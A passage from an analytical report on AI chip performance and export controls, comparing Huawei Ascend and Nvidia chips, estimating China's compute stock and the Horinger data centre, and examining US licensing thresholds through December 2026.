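*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes one later success, a model that reads and generates images, which its developers trained, tested and served entirely on Ascend chips. They had to rebuild the code that runs the model's experts because the original worked only on GPUs. Memory per chip was the tightest constraint in training.

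In June 2026, Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Huawei chips had handled post-training for DeepSeek V4. Post-training adjusts a model already trained on a huge body of text. It usually takes far less computation than that first stage, and much of it can be inference, so it is weaker evidence than a full training run would be. Feng also reported that Chinese chipmakers are still struggling with training. DeepSeek's next model would be a much better test, because the company plans to train it on the next generation of Ascend chips, according to several sources cited by 赵.

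Utilisation figures for Ascend chips should be interpreted carefully because the chips' peak throughput is uncertain. *HyperParallel-FSDP* calculates MFU using a peak of 706 TFLOP/s per 910C. Using 800 TFLOP/s instead would make the MFU for the same run 12% lower. The paper's calculation also counts only the necessary half of the attention computation, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from the usual formula.

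### A worked estimate

An estimate for training has to start from peak speeds, since no matched test is available:

Relative speed = (Ascend peak ÷ Nvidia peak) × (Ascend MFU ÷ Nvidia MFU)

The 910C's peak 16-bit performance is 0.71 to 0.81 times the H100's. The ratio of their MFUs is a matter of judgement. Well-tuned Ascend programs can match Nvidia's on some operations, so 1 is a fair upper limit, while a lower limit of 0.5 allows for weaker software and more interruptions. Multiplying the two ratios puts the 910C's effective performance at 0.35 to 0.8 times the H100's. The 950DT's peak 8-bit performance is 0.18 to 0.22 times the B200's, so the same MFU range puts its effective performance at 0.09 to 0.22 times the B200's.

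The inference figures come from tests instead. For the 910C, the upper limit is Zuo and colleagues' result and the lower limit is the reported 60%. The middle estimate is closer to the upper limit because the method behind that result is known. For the 950DT, the ranges cover the figures in the DeepSeek charts and the news digest.

| Job | One 910C, in H100s | One 950DT, in B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.35–0.8, middle 0.6 | 0.09–0.22, middle 0.15 |
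| Prefill | 0.6–0.9, middle 0.8 | 0.33–0.38, middle 0.36 |
| Decode, busy service | 0.6–0.9, middle 0.8 | 0.36–0.47, middle 0.42 |
| Decode, few requests | unknown | 0.65–0.93 |

The two columns use different baselines and different models, so readers can't combine them to compare the 910C with the 950DT. The inference ranges apply to DeepSeek's models, for which engineers have tuned these chips heavily, so other models could fall below those ranges.

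This report has no comparable tests of the 910B or 950PR, but their specifications allow a rough estimate. A 910B would be worth 0.15 to 0.3 H100s in training, scaling by arithmetic speed, and 0.3 to 0.45 in decode, scaling by memory bandwidth. A 950PR should come close to the 950DT in prefill. It has at most 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth, so it would be worth about 0.15 to 0.2 B200s when decoding in a busy service.

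A CloudMatrix 384 would match 135 to 310 H100s in training, if its chips scale as well as H100s do. A GB200 NVL72 has the peak 16-bit speed of about 180 H100s, so CloudMatrix could be anywhere from 25% slower than the NVL72 to, at best, 70% faster, which is its lead in peak FLOPs. For inference, CloudMatrix would match 230 to 350 H100s. This estimate can't be reliably converted into GB200 racks because the GB200's lead over the H100 in decode varies widely with the model and the speed per user.

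The most useful way to measure training performance would be to time several thousand Ascend chips on a training run of an open model lasting several weeks, including every restart, and compare the result with Nvidia chips on the same job. This would capture both low MFU and failures like those that stopped R2. A short MFU test would reduce uncertainty only about MFU.

An independent tester could compare prefill performance by running DeepSeek's public code on both chips with no cached input, ordinary load balancing and the same limit on time to first token. Repeating the test with a model that DeepSeek did not tune would show how far the result applies to other models.

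Decode estimates still lack a full curve of tokens per chip against speed per user, measured on the same model with current software. DeepSeek could narrow the 950DT's range further by publishing the number of requests each chip handles in its live service, because the estimate falls from 65% of a B200 at 32 requests to 38% at 128.

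## Counting the compute of a company or a country

ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that Chinese organisations had access to about 2.8 million H100e of computing power. Rating just the H20s and Huawei chips in that total by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed raises it to about 4.6 million H100e. The choice of unit therefore matters about as much as the number of chips, which is very uncertain.

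### The procedure

A count adds up the following product for every type of chip:

Usable compute = chips delivered × share installed × share still working × rating per chip

**Chips delivered.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* works out the number of chips from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. For companies that disclose little, an analyst can work back from the memory or power the chips need. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from its memory supplies. It also found that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and that the company's compute grew about fourfold a year once more efficient chips were taken into account. Estimating compute from power requires knowing which chips are used, because at the site power figures given earlier, a gigawatt supports about 600,000 H100e of Hopper chips or 1.2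 million H100e of GB300s.

**Share installed.** Epoch AI counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running. Elsewhere, it assumes that Huawei's chips take four months to go from sale to use. If a stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, 27% of it was sold in the last four months. With that delay, a count of sales would considerably overstate the compute in operation.

**Share still working.** Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have failed or been retired. At the same growth rate, chips more than five years old make up less than 1% of the total, so the omission barely changes the world total. It matters more for an owner that can no longer buy new chips.

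Idle chips are harder to count. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ 15-fold and that reports keep citing high vacancy rates, which they suspect are misleading. An empty building contains no idle chips, so a vacancy rate should reduce a count of chips only if that count was based on buildings or power.

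The **rating per chip** is the only term in the formula that depends on the unit of the total, whether that is H100e, terabytes per second or tokens.

### China's chips in two units

ChinaTalk's total has four parts.

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
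| Rental of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total comes from adding the four lower limits and the four upper limits. That is too wide unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The smuggling figure is the most fragile. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

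More than a third of China's total comes from chips rented in other countries. With those chips, China has about 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimated for the world. Without them it has 9%, close to the 10% share that Bogaart and colleagues give for chips that have ended up in China since 2022 (the American share is 72%). The 14% figure is a better measure of what Chinese developers can use today, while the 9% figure better reflects what they would keep if foreign governments stopped the rentals.

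A ChinaTalk reader pointed to an official Chinese figure of 1.59 million PFLOP/s at the end of 2025. This is a weak check on ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China, because it equals 1.6 million H100e if it refers to FP16 but only 0.8 million if it refers to FP8.

China's total is higher when measured by memory bandwidth because many of its chips have slow arithmetic and fast memory. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100e, but they have as much bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. The 1.25 million Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in its count rise from 701,000 to about 910,000. Most of the other chips are Nvidia models that rate about the same on both measures, so leaving them unchanged gives the total of 4.6 million.

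The world total changes little when chips are counted by memory bandwidth instead of peak FLOPs. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers have shipped 68 to 75 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, equal to that of 20 to 22 million H100s. On this measure, China's share would rise from 14% to about 22%. Both shares are rough, since the estimates may not cover the same period.

Forecasts also depend on how chips are compared. The AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald expected China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 measured by value for training, or 670,000 measured by value for inference. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% of the total. An H200 is worth 0.29 B300s by TPP and 0.6 by bandwidth, about the same ratio as between his two forecasts, though the match may be a coincidence.

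### Growth and production

Li found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, measured by the Inference Performance Index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The index accounts for memory and links. Inference capacity therefore doubled about every five and a half months, and 8-bit compute about every nine months. Growth in inference capacity is the better guide to how many AI agents the world can run, while growth in 8-bit compute is the better guide to how large a training run it can support.

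The gap between Nvidia and Huawei also depends on the unit and on which Huawei chips are included. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Measured in compute, Huawei's output is 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM alone.

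| Nvidia's 2026 output as a multiple of Huawei's | All Huawei chips | Chips with Chinese HBM only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 4 | 25 |
| Compute | 26 | nearly 200 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 18 | 71 |

The 18-fold figure is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's mix of chips. The other bandwidth and compute figures come from Epoch AI or follow directly from its numbers.

Epoch AI breaks down the right-hand column by memory supply. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so the compute gap is nearly 200-fold. The bandwidth gap is a little smaller than the HBM gap because Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the HBM gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it also expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte to grow to ninefold.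 That would still leave a gap of about 100-fold in compute and 32-fold in bandwidth.

The 200-fold figure counts only Huawei chips that use domestic HBM. It leaves out the 430,000 910Cs that Huawei can build from stockpiled and smuggled HBM, which is reasonable for an estimate of what Huawei could sustain by itself. But it also leaves out 750,000 950PRs, which use slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese makers could probably supply. Including the 950PRs would give Huawei about 495,000 H100e and reduce Nvidia's lead to about 46-fold.

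### Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Huawei doesn't publish how many chips the site holds, but *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the number from satellite images.

They identified the cooling units on each roof and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which gives the power of the equipment inside. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the towers suggested which of the remaining buildings were running. They used Huawei's sales four months before each building opened to estimate which chips the building contained.

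Four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reduces that to 216 MW because only about 76% of the racks are reportedly occupied. One of the buildings is not expected to open until late December, so the site currently uses about 170 MW. Treating the 286 MW as power in use would overstate the site's compute by about two-thirds.

The three working buildings hold an estimated 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate implies 1.5 kW per chip, close to the 1.4 kW for a 910C derived earlier from SemiAnalysis' figures.

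Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Even the top of Horinger's range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. If Colossus 2 uses only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its lead in memory bandwidth is smaller, about tenfold.

The unit also affects how much the site appears to grow. Epoch AI expects another building to open in early 2028 with about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs. The building would add 36% to the site's H100e but about 68% to its memory bandwidth, because the 950DT has slower arithmetic and faster memory than the 910C.

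### Two countries with equal totals

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that China already has enough compute to build leading AI models. He said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, that AI is a parallel computing problem, and that China could connect four or ten times as many chips because its energy is free.

ChinaTalk responded with the thought experiment mentioned at the start, in which two countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, each have 2 million H100e.

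| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Newest chips | 300,000, in a handful of data centres | 50,000, scattered over several clusters |
| Middle tier | 600,000 H100s and H800s | 450,000 older Hopper chips and Ascends |
| Remainder | 650,000 older chips | about 6.5 million H20s, older chips and general-purpose hardware |

ChinaTalk explains that the claim about mainstream chips is irrelevant because that category covers chips for cars and washing machines. It also argues that Huaweiopolis would fall behind because of number formats, memory bandwidth and links between chips. This argument is easier to test in a simpler version of the experiment, where each country owns only one type of chip.

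| 2 million H100e of | Chips (millions) | Total memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | Total memory (million GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 0.9 | 7 | 169 |
| Ascend 910C | 2.5 | 8 | 320 |
| Ascend 950DT (144 GB) | 4.0 | 16 | 570 |
| H20 | 13.4 | 53 | 1,280 |

**Number formats.** An 8-bit count leaves out Blackwell chips' extra speed at FP4. By the end of 2025, FP4 was little used in training, and in serving it mainly speeds up prefill. The Ascend 950, like the B200, doubles its speed at FP4. This part of the argument therefore applies to a country with old chips, but not necessarily to one with new Chinese chips.

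For the same total of H100e, a country with weak chips has more memory bandwidth than one with B200s because it needs so many more chips, even though each has slower memory, as ChinaTalk points out. This favours the country with weaker chips when serving many users. The advantage shrinks when models are large, because every server needs its own copy of the weights. The H20s have 7.6 times as much total memory as the B200s, but if each eight-chip server held a 500 GB model, they would still have about four times as much left for caches. However, individual users might get slower answers, and the general-purpose hardware in Huaweiopolis would help much less than H20s. The extra bandwidth has little value in training.

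Links between chips matter most in training. Suppose a training step in Nvidiana takes 10 seconds, 8 for arithmetic and 2 for exchanging updates. Ten times as many chips, each a tenth as fast, would still need 8 seconds for the arithmetic. If the exchange took five times as long, because data had to cross more and slower links, the step would take 18 seconds and the whole run 1.8 times as long. Developers would also have to cope with more failures, and with clusters too far apart to work together efficiently. In serving, one group of chips can answer a user without exchanging data with other groups, but links within each group still matter, especially for large mixture-of-experts models.

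Huang's point about parallel computing is therefore mostly right for serving and only partly right for training. Huaweiopolis could probably serve at least as many users as Nvidiana if most of its chips were H20s or recent Ascends, but it would train a leading model more slowly.

**Energy.** Horinger uses about 2.1 kW of equipment power per H100e, compared with about 0.8 kW for GB300s. At Horinger's size, the difference is about 107 MW, which would cost about $75 million a year at $0.08 per kWh. This is small for a site that cost $6.4 billion, so Huang is right that power need not stop China from using less efficient chips. Yew and Wen (2026) also argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's growing power supply could help it narrow the gap with the United States.

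But a company with cheap power still needs enough chips. A site ten times the size of Horinger would need about 1.05 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. A site four times the size of Horinger would need almost half of those sold. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese AI companies compete with one another, so it is hard to see how one of them would get such a large share.

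### Capacity and use

Peak FLOP/s describe what a stock of chips could do, while the amount of computing in a training run also depends on time and utilisation:

Operations performed = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time in seconds

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for operations performed. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. Other rules have set thresholds for capacity, such as a US executive order of October 2023 that required owners to report computing clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast internal links. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

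Horinger shows how the two kinds of threshold relate. Epoch AI puts its peak at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, or about 0.8 × 10²⁰ at 16 bits. If the whole site trained one model at 16 bits with an MFU of 30%, it would perform 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second:

10²⁵ ÷ (2.4 × 10¹⁹) = about 417,000 seconds, or 4.8 days

Training a model on the scale of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take about eight months. A much smaller site with about 3,250 H100s, only about 3% of the capacity in the American rule, could also reach the EU threshold in 90 days at an MFU of 40%.

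A capacity threshold also needs to specify a precision, because Horinger is above 10²⁰ at 8 bits and below it at 16.

A training threshold doesn't count the computing used to serve a finished model, so serving it doesn't change its legal status. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token, ignoring attention, so it would perform 10²⁵ operations after about 102 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that world demand could be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. If all of those tokens came from a model of this size, inference would use 10²⁵ operations every 7 hours to 6 days.

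Even within training, a count of operations gives little weight to reinforcement learning rollouts. If chips run at 5% of peak during rollouts and 40% during weight updates, an hour of rollouts adds only an eighth as many operations as an hour of updates.

A capacity threshold covers inference hardware because it applies to a site regardless of its use. But if it counts only peak arithmetic, it treats very different sites as equal. At 8 bits, about 50,500 H100s or 338,000 H20s would reach 10²⁰ operations per second, and the H20s would have eight times as much total memory bandwidth. An operator could therefore build a very large decode centre and stay below the threshold. A rule meant to cover large-scale inference would need a second limit based on memory bandwidth, or a requirement to report it.

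## Setting export-control thresholds for chips

In January 2026, the United States published its first limit on the memory bandwidth of AI chips sold to China. Earlier published limits had covered arithmetic speed, chip area and links between chips. Nvidia had repeatedly designed chips for China that fell just below those limits.

American rules use one kind of threshold to determine whether a seller needs a licence and another to determine how officials treat the application. Officials normally refuse applications under a presumption of denial but may approve those under case-by-case review. Nvidia, for example, needs a licence to sell the H200 to China, but since January it has had a real chance of getting one.

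### What the rules have measured

The United States limited computer exports by composite theoretical performance (CTP) until 2006, and by Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) after that. The October 2022 rule in the Federal Register still used APP, with a limit of 0.0128 trillion weighted operations per second for one lightly controlled class of computers. An ordinary laptop now exceeds that, which shows that a limit can come to cover almost every computer if nobody updates it.

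The 2022 rule also introduced the first limits aimed at AI chips. An exporter to China needed a licence if a chip scored at least 4,800 on bits times TOPS, the forerunner of TPP, and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. The 600 GB/s figure excluded connections to volatile memory, which includes HBM. A designer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by lowering either figure. Nvidia lowered the H100's link speed and sold the result as the H800. According to IFP, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it.

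In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the limit on interconnect bandwidth and combined total processing performance (TPP) with performance density. A chip needs a licence if it matches any row of this table.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
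| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The rule in the Federal Register exempted chips below a TPP of 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. It also let exporters send lower-tier chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS first and the agency did not object within 25 days.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, 1% below the limit in the third row, and a density of 2.9, 9% below the limit in the fourth. Nvidia lowered both figures by slowing the arithmetic on a full-size H100 die. The rule set no limit on memory.

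In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. IFP points out that the control applied only to HBM sold separately. Chinese internet companies could still buy H20s with 96 GB of HBM attached, even though Chinese chipmakers could no longer legally buy the stacks.

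In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia said the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government set this condition in a letter to Nvidia, so other exporters had no published figure to check their chips against.

The government's stated concern was that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. KPMG (2022) quotes the legal definition of a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 PFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 PFLOP/s at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP had calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, so they would have needed to spread them across around 500 separate data centres to stay below it.

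By October 2025, the United States had relaxed the restriction and approved limited H20 exports, but Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the chip, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports.

### "And" or "or"

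BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that announcement into effect in January. It moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. (HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips.) The MI325X falls narrowly under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

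The regulation joins the two limits with "and", so a chip qualifies if it is below both. All other applications still face a presumption of denial. The law firm Morgan Lewis reads the rule the same way in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Some commentators use "or" instead, perhaps because a chip fails if it reaches either limit.

Whether the rule joins its limits on TPP and bandwidth with "and" or "or" matters for chips that are strong in only one of them. Nvidia's 2025 design for the Rubin CPX had a TPP of 80,000 but a bandwidth of only 2,000 GB/s. If the rule said "or", that chip would qualify on bandwidth alone, despite having almost four times the permitted TPP.

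Even if a chip qualifies, its sale to China may not delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries stay under the presumption of denial, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first.

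Of the policy's conditions, the cap on volume has the largest effect on chip design. The total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product sold for use in the United States. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so none can be exported. To sell China another chip like the H800 or the H20 under this policy, Nvidia would have to sell at least two in the United States for every one it exported to China.

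The definition of memory bandwidth counts GDDR as well as HBM, so a designer can't avoid the limit by switching from one to the other. It excludes SRAM. It also excludes DRAM that a chip reaches over its interconnect, if the applicant reports that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule doesn't limit either.

### Six chips under the rules

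The table applies four sets of limits to six chips and assumes that the links of the last two exceed 600 GB/s. The December 2024 rule would affect none of the six because it covers only separate memory stacks.

| Chip | October 2022 | October 2023 | April 2025 | January 2026 | Where the ruling and the chip's usefulness diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | No licence | Licence | Below the H20's bandwidth | Below both limits, but no allowance | 2022: as fast as the H100 within a chip |
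| H20 | No licence | No licence | Licence | Below both limits, but no allowance | 2023: more bandwidth than the banned H100 |
| H200 | Licence | Licence | Licence | Case by case | 2026: treated more leniently than the similar B30A |
| B30A (planned) | Licence | Licence | Licence | Presumption of denial | 2026: excluded only because of its FP4 speed |
| Groq 3 LPU | Licence | Licence | Unclear | Below both limits | 2026: its 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth counts as zero |
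| Intel Xeon 6980P | Licence | Licence | Below the H20's bandwidth | Case by case | 2022 and 2023: a general-purpose processor with slow memory |

The Xeon is a server CPU with 128 cores, each with a matrix unit that can do 1,024 multiply-accumulates per cycle at 8 bits. At 3.2 GHz, its top frequency with all cores busy, the formula gives a TPP of about 6,700, which is above 4,800. At its base frequency of 2.0 GHz, the TPP is about 4,200, which could still fall in the lower tier. Yet the Xeon's memory bandwidth is at most about a fifth of the H20's, so it would be a poor choice for serving a large model. In 2023, the measure therefore covered an ordinary server processor but not the H20, which Nvidia had built for AI.

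The LPU shows the reverse problem. Dividing the LPX rack's FP8 peak among its 256 chips gives each a TPP of about 9,800, so exporting one requires a licence. The chip has no HBM, and its DRAM bandwidth is zero under the January definition. Yet the rack produces tokens for a single user faster than any GPU service in the August benchmark. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the new policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when it took effect. That probably excludes the LPU, but a limit based on release date is a weak substitute for one based on the relevant memory.

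A limit on SRAM capacity would not separate an LPU from the Xeon. Every modern processor has fast SRAM caches, and the Xeon has about 500 MB of cache, as much SRAM as an LPU has. A regulator would instead have to measure how fast a chip can read a model's weights from wherever they are stored.

The B30A, a chip that Nvidia planned for China, would be half a B300. By the figures used earlier, it would have an FP8 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s and 4.0 TB/s of bandwidth. The H200 has 1,979 TFLOP/s and 4.8 TB/s. The B30A would therefore be only 14% faster than the H200 for training at FP8, and 17% slower for decode with few users. Its TPP is about 27,000 because of its FP4 speed. Without FP4, its TPP would be 18,000, well within the January limit. Treating the two chips differently makes sense if Chinese developers can use FP4 for most of their work, because the B30A at FP4 would be 3.4 times as fast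 as the H200 at FP8.

### Should the United States have sold the H20?

IFP and ChinaTalk argued for restricting the H20, while Nvidia and the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued for selling it. The argument for restriction starts with the premise that inference matters for building advanced models as well as serving them. IFP points out that developers use inference to generate training data and run reinforcement learning. The rollout measurements described earlier support this.

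The next premise is that the H20 is good at inference. IFP's claim that it is 20% faster than the H100 is too general, as explained earlier, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100, so the H20 could be very useful to them without being faster.

IFP also argued that those companies had no equivalent alternative. American regulations treat a foreign product as an alternative only if it is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity. On quality, IFP relied on the 60% rating of Huawei's 910C, which looks low beside the later CloudMatrix tests. Its point about quantity has held up better. The 1.3 million H20s on order had a combined bandwidth of 5.2 million TB/s, more than the roughly 3.8 million TB/s of all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Measured by peak FLOPs, the same order equals about 195,000 H100e,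 less than a quarter of Huawei's 880,000, so it looks much less important in TPP than in bandwidth.

The last premise is that sales to China leave fewer chips for everyone else. IFP cites Jensen Huang's statement that manufacturing capacity is Nvidia's real constraint. Each new H20 uses a die that could have gone into an H100, which has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed. This doesn't apply to H20s that Nvidia had already built, because it could not turn them into H100s.

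Defenders of the sales can accept much of this. They point out that the H20 is slow at the arithmetic-heavy parts of training, which makes it safer to sell than an H100. Their main argument is that if Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will spend the money on Huawei's Ascend chips and write software for them, making Huawei a stronger competitor in China and abroad. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave a related reason for allowing the H200, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

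IFP replies that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity, not customers, and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for it whatever the United States does. China's ban on H20 purchases fits this reply, as does White House adviser David Sacks's remark that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). But DeepSeek has written and published a lot of Ascend software, the kind of investment Nvidia warned about. DeepSeek might have done some of this even with plentiful H20s, since the Chinese government wants domestic chips to succeed.

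The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether Huawei can sell every chip it makes. If it can, an H20 sold to China adds to the country's total compute, but if Huawei has chips left over, the H20 partly replaces an Ascend. Huawei could make only about 240,000 chips in 2026 with Chinese HBM, so for now most H20 sales probably add to the total, and the case for restriction looks stronger. The case for selling would improve if Chinese memory production grows as quickly as Epoch AI expects by 2028.

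### Estimates for the H200 and B30A

The B30A's lower performance per chip hardly matters, because a developer could make up for it by using more chips. The B30A would have one die and four HBM stacks, half as many of each as the B300, and would cost about half as much. IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. A Chinese developer could pay that premium, or the state could subsidise it.

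IFP describes the B30A as more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and more than 18 times above the control threshold. The first figure depends on the choice of measure, and the second on the choice of threshold. The first compares total processing performance (TPP), which for the B30A is based on its FP4 performance. At 8 bits the ratio is 7.6, and the two chips have the same memory bandwidth. The second evidently uses a TPP of 1,600, the lowest in the 2023 rule, which applies only to chips above a certain performance density. The B30A's TPP is about six times the general limit of 4,800.

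| IFP's scenario for 2026 | American compute relative to China's |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times |
| No legal exports, 4% of American chips smuggled | 11–12 times |
| B30A exports, cautious assumptions | 4 times or less |
| B30A and similar chips, most aggressive assumptions | 0.9 times |

These figures count new chips in B300-equivalents. The differences between the scenarios come mostly from volume. Even the cautious export scenarios assume that China buys 26% of the chips Nvidia planned to produce. A few thousand B30As would barely change the comparison, but a very large number of weaker chips could change it a lot.

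Under the January policy, volume is the main uncertainty for the H200 too. Grunewald forecasts that H200s will make up about 60% of the compute China acquires in 2026, which implies roughly 660,000 chips. Their combined arithmetic speed would be about three-quarters that of Huawei's 2026 output, and their combined bandwidth more than four-fifths. The 50% cap would allow that many only if Nvidia had sold at least 1.3 million H200s in the United States. Imports would be far lower if China continued to reject the chip.

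### The law in December 2026

For direct sales to China, the 2023 limits determine which chips need a licence, and the January 2026 limits determine which applications get case-by-case review. Most changes since January concern Chinese companies outside China. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

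Renting was a clearer gap because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply more than a third of China's compute, which suggests that the gap was significant.

A rule that took effect on 19 November is intended to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres already above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.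 The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned customers. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The November rule also formally rescinded most of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That framework gave countries quotas measured in total TPP. One exception, BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, let exporters send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

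Congress has considered going further. The SCALE Act would tie export thresholds to the level of Chinese chips, and IFP mentions the proposed Chip Security Act as a way to prevent smuggling. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Designs for a better threshold

A good threshold should cover the chips that matter, be easy to check and hard to design around, and avoid restricting ordinary trade. These aims conflict, and the five main threshold designs make different trade-offs.

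| Design | Coverage | Ease of checking | Resistance to redesign | Burden on ordinary trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several limits at once | Good, if they include every kind of memory | High | Fair if exceeding any limit is enough, poor if a chip must exceed all | Moderate |
| Workload score | Best for the chosen workload | Low if measured, fair if calculated | Good | Moderate to high |
| System-level limit | Good for large sites | Low | Fair, because operators can split sites | Low for chip buyers, high for data centres |
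| Volume cap | Good for national totals | Fair, apart from smuggling | Good | High if it applies worldwide |
| Limit tied to Chinese chips | Depends on the measure | Low | Fair | Uncertain |

How a rule combines its limits matters as much as the numbers. The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia had to lower just one. A rule that applies when a chip exceeds either limit forces designers to stay below both, but it also catches more ordinary products. IFP suggested either adding memory bandwidth as a further limit or controlling any data-centre chip packaged with restricted HBM. The HBM option would be simple to check and would have caught the H20 but not the Xeon. It would miss the LPU and the Rubin CPX, because neither uses HBM.

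Exempting chips that are modest in every respect could reduce the burden on ordinary trade. For example, a rule could ignore chips with both a TPP below 8,000 and a bandwidth below 1 TB/s. That would exempt the Xeon but keep the H20 under control because of its bandwidth.

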